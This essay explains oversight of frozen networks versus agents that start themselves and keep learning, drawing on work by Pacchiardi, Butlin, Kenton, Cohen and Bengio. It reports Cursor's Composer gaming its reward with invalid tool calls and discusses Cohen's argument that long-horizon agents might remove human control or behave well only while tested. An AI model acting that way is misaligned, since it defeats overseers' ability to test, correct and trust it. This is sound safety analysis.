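# Do Self-Starting, Continually Learning AI Agents Need a Different Kind of Oversight from Input-Output Neural Networks?

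## Fixed networks, agents and systems that keep learning

Overseeing an AI system consists of predicting, monitoring and controlling what it does. Predicting means working out, before people rely on a system, what it will and will not do. The main tool for this is pre-release testing of the system's abilities and behaviour. Monitoring means watching the system in use closely enough to notice harm or a change in behaviour. Controlling means limiting what the system can do, stopping it, and undoing its effects where possible.

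All three tasks are easiest with a neural network that stays the same after release and produces an output only when someone sends it an input. Many AI systems on sale in 2026 instead start work on a timer or when an email arrives, fetch their own information, and carry material from one session into the next. Some researchers think these systems differ in kind from an input-output network and need a different sort of oversight. Others see a difference of degree. A third view is that nobody can maintain this distinction in practice, because an input-output network is so easy to turn into an agent.

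### A network as a function

A neural network is a large arrangement of arithmetic operations whose output for a given input is determined by numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs score well on some measure. The developer then usually stops adjusting them, which leaves a fixed function. With weights θ and input x, the network computes p(· | θ, x), a probability for each possible output.

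In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Two people who send the same text may therefore get different answers, but the probabilities behind those answers are the same for both and will be the same in six months. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), call this temporal and user invariance and argue that current testing depends on it, because a result from the released version describes what every user gets only if the system has not changed since. A system with this property is called frozen, meaning that its weights do not change in use and it carries nothing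 from one query to the next.

Developers replace their models, but each version stays the same while people are using it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it.

### The loop that makes an agent

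A network on its own computes an output and does nothing else. It cannot open a file or send an email. The surrounding software (developers often call it the scaffold or harness) does those things. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test:

1. The software assembles an input from the programmer's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
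2. The network returns text. This may be a finished answer, or a request in a set format to run one of the tools.
3. The software recognises the tool request, checks it against whatever permissions the developer has set, and runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the text so far and calls the network again with this longer input.
5. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool request, or until a limit on time or cost ends it.

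An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment over several steps, where each action can affect what it observes next. In an agent built on a fixed network, every call to the network uses the same weights and so evaluates the same function, but each output helps determine the next input. The term "agent" covers both the network and its software, so an agent can gain new abilities without any change to the weights, for example if a developer adds a tool for making payments or removes the limit on steps.

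### Initiative, chosen inputs and continual learning

Discussions of "autonomous agents" tend to conflate three properties, any of which can occur without the other two. Initiative is a system's ability to begin acting without a new human request, on a timer, in response to an outside event or on its own schedule. A system chooses its own inputs when its outputs determine what information it receives next, through searches, web pages or calls to outside services. Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed system caused by its own experience. The change may be in its weights, its tools or its stored memory, which is text or data that the system writes during use and reads in later sessions.

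An AI system can be very simple and still start work on its own. *How to Build and Schedule Local AI Assistants for Daily Tasks* (Shah, 2026) explains how to run a language model on a personal computer under a scheduler, which starts it at set times to write daily digests. A scheduled script can give the model the same instructions and the same folder every morning and keep nothing afterwards. The model then runs without anyone making a request that day, but it is still a fixed function, and the script alone determines its input.

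The first release of ChatGPT agent chose its own inputs but did not start tasks itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes how it selected tools and navigated websites when given a task such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. Isa Fulford, one of its developers, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user", and that memory for agents would become important.

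The clearest case of continual learning alone is Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types in Cursor's code editor. Cursor retrains Tab on whether users accept or reject each suggestion, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Tab responds to typing and works on the code that the editor passes to it, so it has neither of the other two properties in any strong sense. Social media feeds, which adjust to each user's interests in real time, are a more familiar example.

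Each property complicates a different part of oversight. If a system starts its own runs, nobody may be at the keyboard when one begins, which makes monitoring harder. If it chooses its own inputs, testers cannot list beforehand what it will read. If it keeps learning, the system in use may no longer be the one they tested. A system with all three properties is harder to oversee than a system with only one, because it could start itself at three in the morning, read a web page that no person selected, and save a note that affects every later run.

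### Internal state and the four cases

Pacchiardi and colleagues put all this into a short piece of mathematics. They divide use into sessions, each with its own context window (the text that a model can take in at once), and divide sessions into turns, each an input and an output. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z. The state is everything the system carries forward that affects its next output, including the conversation so far, stored memory and the weights. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output y from the distribution

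p(· | z, x).

The environment then returns some feedback r, such as a test result or a user's correction, and the system's update rule, here written U, produces the next state:

z′ = U(z, x, y, r).

In a frozen system, U leaves the state z at its starting value, so the output distribution depends only on x. This is the fixed function described above. In any other system, z can change, so the same x can produce a different output distribution. The formalism is a simplified relative of the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making by an actor that sees only part of its surroundings. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out how the surroundings evolve because they are interested in the update rule.

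They distinguish four cases, according to which part of the state moves.

| Case | What changes in use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that answers each query separately |
| Learning within a session | The conversation so far | Until the session ends | A long chat in which early messages affect later answers |
| Learning through stored memory | Notes, files or other saved data | Across sessions, until deletion | Chatbot memory; an agent that edits its own instruction files |
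| Learning in the weights | The weights | Across sessions, until further training | A model that trains on its users' reactions |

One system can combine several of these. Stored memory and weight changes can be specific to one user or shared across all of a company's users. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off retraining by a customer and the release of new versions, because people do these deliberately and the system is not adapting automatically to experience.

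Much of the apparent disagreement about whether current systems "really learn" comes from writers using different definitions. Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three of the non-frozen cases as continual learning, so almost every chatbot qualifies. Barez reserves the term for changes in the weights, partly because a harmful pattern in the weights is harder to delete than a harmful document. Very few products qualify under that definition. A definition that requires lasting change falls between these two, since it includes saved notes but excludes a conversation that leaves nothing behind.

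In the formalism, chosen inputs and learning also interact, because a system's output can affect its next input. A user may read an answer and react to it, or the output may itself select the next input by naming a tool to call. Either way, z affects y, y affects the next x, and that x goes into the next z. Copies of a system that were identical on release can then come to behave differently as they meet different users and tasks. A system's trajectory is the path its behaviour takes as its experience accumulates, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study trajectories instead of single snapshots. Drift is change in a deployed system's behaviour away from the behaviour that was tested.

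### The same question on day 1 and day 90

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to write a function that retries a failed payment request, then sends exactly the same question and code again 89 days later. The supplier has released no new version in between.

If the assistant is frozen, each possible answer is as likely on day 90 as on day 1, though the wording may differ because the software picks tokens at random. The assistant will not have learned about any useful library released in the meantime. But if it is an agent that opens the project's files itself, those files will have changed over three months, so the later steps of its loop will receive different inputs. Its answer may then differ a lot, even though only its surroundings have changed.

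If the system learns only within a session, a new session on day 90 starts from the same place as on day 1 and gives the same result as the frozen system. Within a session, though, if the programmer mentions at ten o'clock that the payment provider sometimes charges twice, an answer at eleven can include a check for duplicate charges. A new session the next morning won't have that information. If the programmer had kept one session open for all 90 days, the question would come after a very long conversation. The earlier conversation can help, but Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that both abilities and safeguards can degrade as a conversation grows.

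With stored memory, the assistant may have saved notes by day 90 that the team uses its own library for retries, that the provider limits requests per minute, and that this programmer dislikes long comments. The surrounding software puts the relevant notes before the question, so the network receives different text but is still the same function as on day 1. If someone erases the notes, the day-1 distribution returns. A colleague with different notes gets a different answer on the same day. If the team changed payment providers in week six, an outdated note about the old provider can keep spoiling answers until a person or a program removes it.

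If the weights have changed by day 90, the network computes a different function. The distribution of its answers can then differ even in a new session with an empty memory, and even for questions unrelated to payments, because the same weights produce every answer. This programmer may not have caused the change, since a supplier that pools feedback trains on everyone's. In one of Barez's thought experiments, a coding assistant of this sort learns about software flaws from security researchers and so becomes better at exploiting them. In another, most users who object to a refusal have honest reasons, and training on their satisfaction gradually makes the assistant refuse less. Neither scenario requires an attacker, or even a mistake by anyone in particular.

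### Learned agents and learning agents

Experience shapes a learned agent's weights during training, after which the developer fixes them, whereas a learning agent is still changing. For example, a chess program's network might train on millions of games against itself and then go on sale with fixed weights. The program may plan many moves ahead and beat any human, but if it keeps no record of its games, it could lose a thousand of them to the same trick and be just as likely to fall for it again. An agent's skill at pursuing a goal is separate from its ability to change through experience. The term "machine learning" is unhelpful here because it covers both kinds of agent.

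The wording comes from an online essay, *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, whose author has since withdrawn most of its argument. The author argued that people who compare ChatGPT with a child learning to speak confuse ChatGPT with the process that produced it. In the author's analogy, training corresponds to evolution, the weights to DNA, and only what the model takes from the current conversation to what a person learns in life. One commenter objected that the weights are a poor match for DNA because people learn nearly everything they know during their own lifetimes. The author accepted most of the criticism and, after thinking more about how models learn within a conversation, came to take the boundaries between types of learning less seriously.

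The distinction itself does not depend on the analogy with evolution. A learned agent that is no longer learning differs from a learning agent in that its state z returns to its starting value after each use. But the author's later doubts point to a real difficulty with sorting systems into these two categories. Training can give a network with fixed weights the ability to make good use of new information, so the same network can be a learning agent within each session and a learned agent across sessions. If it is also given a file of notes, it keeps learning between sessions without any change to its weights.

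### What products did in late 2026

Stored memory was common by then. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the model could save facts during a conversation, mostly when a user told it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without a request. The June 2026 version relies on this process much more heavily and revises memories as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. In the terms used above, the state now changes between sessions.

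OpenAI brought initiative to a mass product on September 29, 2026, when it launched Dots, an always-on assistant that works in the background and can learn what matters to a user over time (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When its user is not working with it, it reads the connected apps to find ways to help, using only tools that cannot change anything, according to OpenAI's launch page, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it. Dots thus have all three properties, though at least in that case a human approved the action first. OpenAI first offered them only on two paid plans and in a trial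 for large companies.

Other products had moved the same way. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, likens Dots to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse, and *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away* describes how users of the code editor VS Code can schedule an agent to check their project every morning. OpenAI was also testing a mode in which Codex, its coding agent, would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions until someone put it "to sleep", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in Wired. A person decides once when the morning check should run, whereas in the Codex mode the model's own output would determine what it does next.

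Always-on agents use the same core loop as any other agent and spend most of their time idle, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026). When an event arrives, the loop runs, the software saves information about what happened, and everything stops until the next event. The guide names five parts that surround the loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for delivering work to the user. The inbox is usually a database table where outside services leave events for a background program to pick up. This prevents two simultaneous events from starting competing runs and a crash from losing an event. The information an agent carries from one run to the next is also kept in the parts surrounding the loop, so this design belongs to the stored-memory case.

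Learning by updating the weights was much rarer. Early in 2026 both Lawfare, a publication on law and security, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that the leading models did not do this once in use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a network's earlier abilities. Google researchers had proposed designs in which some weights change quickly and others slowly or not at all, but had shown them only in models far smaller than commercial ones. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was no breakthrough and probably just made a model "forget a little bit less".

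Yet at least one widely used type of product already trained on data from its own use. Besides Tab, Cursor has a larger coding model, Composer, which works as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company retrains it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward scores, adjusts all the weights, tests for any serious loss of ability, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

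Composer is hard to classify as either a fixed network or a system that keeps learning. Each version is trained, frozen and tested before release, in the usual order, and doesn't change while people use it. But someone who uses Composer for a week may encounter dozens of versions, each shaped by what users did with the previous one. That is closer to learning in the weights than to the occasional new release that Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude.

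Composer learned some behaviors that Cursor did not want. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

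## The case that agents differ in kind

Composer made invalid tool calls because they let it avoid a penalty. People who think agents are a different kind of system believe the important property is that an agent produces an output for the sake of its consequences, as Composer did. Holden Karnofsky looked for this property in what software does with an output after the AI computes it. Others have looked for it in how a system learned to produce its outputs, or in whether it would produce different ones if the world worked differently.

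### Displaying an action and carrying it out

In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of future AI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

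Karnofsky compared two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely effects and the other actions that scored well, whereas an agent executes A. The tool searches for a high value of P but has no instruction to bring one about, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in what it displays. He called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. He also distinguished it from an "oracle", the Institute's term for an AI with its own goals that people confine and question.

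On this account, the difference lies entirely in the surrounding software. A coding assistant is a tool if it shows a programmer a proposed change and waits, and an agent if its software applies the change at once, even though the weights and the proposed change are the same. A tool is easier to oversee because a person sees each action before it takes effect.

Some objected that scoring the options well may require collecting data, which is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool can treat its existing data, D, as fixed and report what further data it would collect and why. People could then stop reviewing a given kind of request once it had proved safe. A tool in this sense does not choose its own inputs, or chooses them only from a short approved list. ChatGPT agent picks its own web pages, so it is well outside that limit.

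The safety of a tool depends heavily on how well it summarizes its plans. A plan from a very capable AI might consist of thousands of commands, and people could judge it only by reading the AI's description. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that writing a good summary is therefore nearly the whole problem. Other critics replied that people would soon turn tools into agents anyway. Karnofsky did not deny that some would, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless builders.

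Karnofsky's argument also depends on programmers being able to separate scoring options from executing them, which he thought they could do in nearly all software of the time. A neural network may go straight from an image of a game to a move, without producing a list of alternatives and expected effects that anyone could display. The software can still hold back the move for review, but the reviewer learns much less than a driver looking at three routes. To understand why the network produces that move, the reviewer has to find out how it learned to do so.

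### Dretske's bird and an image classifier

Machine learning researchers call some systems agents and not others, depending on how they train the systems. Butlin (2022) defends this practice in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. The paper concerns minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and other things, so a system can qualify without emotions or reflection.

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. For a system's behaviour B to be an action, three things must hold:

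1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees red pellets, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. Dretske would say that the state comes to represent red pellets because it correlates with them, and that the bird's belief that red pellets are in front of it now causes it to eat.

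The requirement to learn excludes simple devices and plants. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but its designer made that connection. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin thinks a full answer would take more work, but grants Dretske the point.

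Butlin's own objection is that the theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, a program gave it an image, compared its output with the correct label, adjusted the weights to make the correct label more likely, and went on to the next image. Some pattern of activity inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, the pattern came to cause the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it pursues no goal. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which nobody considers an agent.

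According to Butlin, AlexNet has no sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the output does not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a numerical reward that does not indicate what the best output would have been, and the output affects the next input. A system must therefore learn which outputs lead to situations where more reward is available in order to do well over a whole episode.

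Butlin amends Dretske's theory accordingly. On his version, something is an agent exactly when learning has helped determine which outputs it gives to which inputs, and that learning process is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value when information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it serves to increase some form of feedback over episodes of interaction. In other words, an agent has learned to behave instrumentally, producing outputs because they lead to better results later.

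### How credit travels backwards

Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games with a method called Q-learning. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's current estimate of the value of the best action available in s′, the state it has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

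Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first, the player can take a coin worth 5, which ends the game, or go through a door, which gives no reward. In the second, the player can take a coin worth 10, also ending the game. Every estimate starts at zero, and γ is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, this example applies each correction in full, whereas real programs usually apply a fraction of it.

| Action tried | Correction | New estimate |
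|---|---|---|
| Take the coin in room 1 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Go through the door | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Take the coin in room 2 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Go through the door again, in a later game | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

Going through the door has still never produced a reward itself, but its estimate is now 9 and the nearer coin's is 5, so the system goes through the door. In a longer game, the estimate for whatever action leads to the first room would rise next, and so on back to the start. The second row also shows why such systems have to try actions that look bad. The estimate there is 5 for the coin in room 1 and 0 for the door, so a program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never have found the second coin.

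A supervised learner can end up with the same behaviour, but only if somebody else has already worked out that the door is better. Its training data would pair the first room with the label "door", and training would compare its output with that label and correct the difference, without using the second room.

The discount factor, γ, determines how much later rewards count. With γ below 0.5, the door would be worth less than 5 and the system would take the first coin. With γ at zero, the correction reduces to R − Q(s, a), and the system learns only the immediate reward for each action.

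Other methods also pass Butlin's test. A system called R-Max learns a model of which states follow which actions, then looks ahead several steps and picks the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. Monte Carlo methods average the reward that followed each action across many complete games. But a planner given a finished model by its programmer is not an agent by this test, since it hasn't learned anything. Programs for "multi-armed bandit" problems generally fail too. They learn which of several options gives the most reward, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, but their choices don't change the situation they face next.

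Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent either. When the model is in use, software adds each word it produces to its input, so it would often help to choose a word for what it makes possible later. But the model couldn't have learned to do this, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. Butlin says that an agent would need training in which outputs affect later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Developers supply both when they use reinforcement learning to train a model to complete tasks with many steps. By Butlin's argument, many of the AI products sold as agents in 2026 are therefore agents, although the basic language models of 2022 were not.

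### Whether the system would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has discovered this over repeated trials will start going left. It will also change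 direction if the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

A causal test for agents has an advantage over one that looks only at performance, because a system can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues turn the causal test into a procedure. An investigator changes how one variable in a system depends on others, gives the system time to adapt, records which behaviours change, and uses the results to draw a diagram of who decides what and for what purpose. They want safety researchers to use such diagrams to work out an AI system's incentives, because researchers who only assume where the agents are can get those incentives wrong.

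A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because developers freeze it and it no longer adapts. They think detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the creation process. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on where the investigator draws its boundary, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between agents and other systems.

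### Why tests of long-term planners may mislead

If agents choose outputs for their consequences, they may choose some because those outputs will pass a test. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) bases a proposal for regulation on this. It covers long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it is expected to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning system with a long time horizon.

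The horizon matters for the same reason γ did in the two-room game. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its value. At 0.99 it keeps about 60%, so a system can gain a lot from actions whose rewards come much later.

Cohen and colleagues consider an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward, and people who may at some point withhold that reward. The system would get more reward if it could take people out of the loop, so it has a strong incentive to do so if it gets the chance. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024, lead author Michael Cohen listed the assumptions behind a fuller version of the argument. The system must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must be unable to rule out in advance that interfering with its reward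 signal would increase its reward, and must be able to test this without losing much. Finally, it must have available some course of action that would actually defeat human control. No current product is known to meet all of these conditions, and the argument does not show what a weaker system will do.

Under those assumptions, testers can't give the system a real opportunity to escape, because it might take it. They can simulate one, but this works only if the system can't tell the difference. If it can, and people will release it only if it passes, it has a strong incentive to behave well until it is released. Cohen told the podcast that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that simulated tests work on the best systems of the day, and that these would provide no evidence about a system able to recognise the tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent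 might not need to recognise a test, because it could act harmlessly until a fixed date by which it was likely to be in use.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This kind of oversight differs from testing a system and then deciding whether to release it. Cohen would relax the rule if researchers found a way to verify that such a system was safe.

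Cohen doesn't extend the argument to systems that learn by imitating people. An imitator becomes more like a person as it improves, whereas a reward maximiser gets better at obtaining reward by whatever means. He called the language models of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their ability from imitating human text. He has also proposed a reinforcement learner that would work in a sealed room and maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens. It could understand how its actions affect the wider world, but would gain nothing from affecting it. So even Cohen thinks the danger comes from agents with long horizons, not from every system that Butlin would call an agent.

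Part of the dilemma has since appeared in practice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that models can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and then restored limited access. This shows that tests can miss a persistent agent's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised the tests, which may have been too short or too narrow. The failures were also recoverable, whereas Cohen's argument concerns systems whose first serious failure might not be.

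### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If the danger comes from agency, developers could try to build very capable AI without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. They divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others), and intelligence (its knowledge and reasoning). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most routes to loss of control.

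Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only actions would be to compute probabilities in answer to questions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use these theories, weighted by plausibility, to answer the questions.

The proposal resembles Karnofsky's tool but relies more on constraining how the system is trained. A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. If developers trained it to be as accurate as possible over the long run, it could learn to give answers that make the world more predictable, because those answers would score well. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it leads customers to withdraw their money.

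In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". The system, now called the Predictor, trains on a fixed data set, and the effects of its published answers must not influence that training. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two saved versions based on how their forecasts turned out in use. They may record such outcomes as ordinary observations in a larger data set, but only for a later training run. This turns the difference Butlin found between AlexNet and DQN into an engineering rule. The Predictor can learn that a forecast would cause a bank run, just as it can learn about storms, but training does not reward it for causing one.

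The Predictor could also pick up goals from the text it learns from, since people write about what they want and fear. The design would convert each ordinary source into a record that somebody made a claim. If a character in a story begs not to die, the Predictor would have to explain that sentence as evidence about the author and the story, instead of learning to continue it. Bengio and colleagues state what this conversion must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

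They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. For illustration, if R were at most one in a million and C at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. How reassuring the theorem is depends on two arguments from Bengio and colleagues. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is probably small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

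The proof covers only the Predictor, not its misuse by people or the safety of any agent built around it. As the 2025 paper describes, a program could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the resulting observations. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Predictor as a guardrail for agents, where it would estimate the harm from a proposed action and block the action if the estimate exceeds some threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, and recommends adding independent verification and operational controls to the Predictor's forecast.

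Bengio and colleagues also say that each pillar of agency is a matter of degree, which makes a difference in kind harder to defend. They can still hold that systems above some level of agency need different treatment, just as a society can set an age of majority although people grow up gradually. Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy, whose work the Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes, suggest that regulators measure a system's agency directly, match the limits to the risks of each use, and set a hard ceiling. This approach would require a reliable measure of agency, but not a natural boundary between agents and other systems.

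### Frozen agents, and learners that are not agents

On each of these accounts of agency, the line between agents and non-agents differs from the line between systems that keep learning and frozen ones. Suppose developers train a game-playing network by reinforcement learning and then fix its weights. In use, it maps inputs to outputs as AlexNet does. Butlin concludes that the network is still an agent, because a process sensitive to instrumental value explains why it produces those outputs. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, it generally isn't one, because it will no longer adapt. The table applies both criteria to this network and to other examples from Butlin's paper.

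| System | Learns in use? | Agent for Butlin? | Agent for Kenton and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet after training | No | No | No |
| Game player trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | No | Yes | Generally no, though its training process is |
| Network trained by supervised learning to copy that player | No | No | No |
| Bandit program that is still learning | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
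| Game player that is still learning by reinforcement | Yes | Yes, increasingly | Yes |

A news site might use a bandit program to learn which of four headlines attracts the most clicks. If readers' tastes change, the program changes its choice, so it passes the causal test. It fails Butlin's test because it never learns to choose one headline so that a later one will attract more clicks.

The two criteria raise different problems for oversight. A test result for a frozen game player does not go out of date, but the test may not have been informative. A fixed function can give harmless outputs for inputs that look like a test and harmful ones for inputs that don't, and reinforcement learning could produce such a function if that behavior earned more reward in training. Cohen's dilemma therefore applies to frozen systems too. A test result for the headline program can be out of date within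 a week, but nothing in the program's training would teach it to behave differently for testers.

The copied game player is a harder case for Butlin. It makes the same moves as the original, and the only difference is that it learned them from labelled examples. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history as well as present behaviour. For someone supervising the two networks, identical behaviour is equally dangerous whatever its origin. The history mainly helps to predict how each network will respond to untested inputs, where the copy may behave differently from the original.

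Frozen language models complicate the causal test as well. If a command starts doing the opposite of what it used to, an agent built on fixed weights can read the error messages and change its approach within the session, and with stored memory it can remember what it learned for the next one. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier, 2024) makes this sort of accumulation part of its definition of an agent, whose actions and goals are always influenced by its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment. The leading language models of the time did not qualify as agents, but van Lier thought that placing a model in a suitable architecture, with added modules, might produce one. On that view, a developer could turn a model into an agent without training it further.

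## The case that the difference is one of degree

Butlin's criterion counts a game-playing system that has stopped learning as an agent, but the causal test generally doesn't. Someone who thinks agents and input-output networks differ only in degree would expect such disagreements, because on that view every sharp line between them depends on a choice about where the system ends or how much change counts as learning.

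### A lifelong learner as a fixed function

The mathematics of a frozen network also covers a system that never stops learning. In the notation used earlier, if a system starts in state z₀ and its update rule is U, its state after one turn is

z₁ = U(z₀, x₁, y₁, r₁),

and after two turns it is

z₂ = U(U(z₀, x₁, y₁, r₁), x₂, y₂, r₂).

However long the updating continues, the state depends only on z₀, U and the history h of inputs, outputs and feedback. Since z₀ and U stay the same, a fixed function F(h, x) gives the distribution of the next output. If the updating is partly random, for example because a training program shuffles its examples, F averages over the states that the history could have produced. The coding assistant that changed its answer between day 1 and day 90 computed the same F on both days, but its history was longer on day 90.

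AI researchers have long defined agents in roughly this way. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, describes an agent's behaviour as a function that maps everything it has perceived to an action. Abel, Precup and colleagues use a similar definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and accept the consequence that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Russell and Norvig present the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. Someone could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

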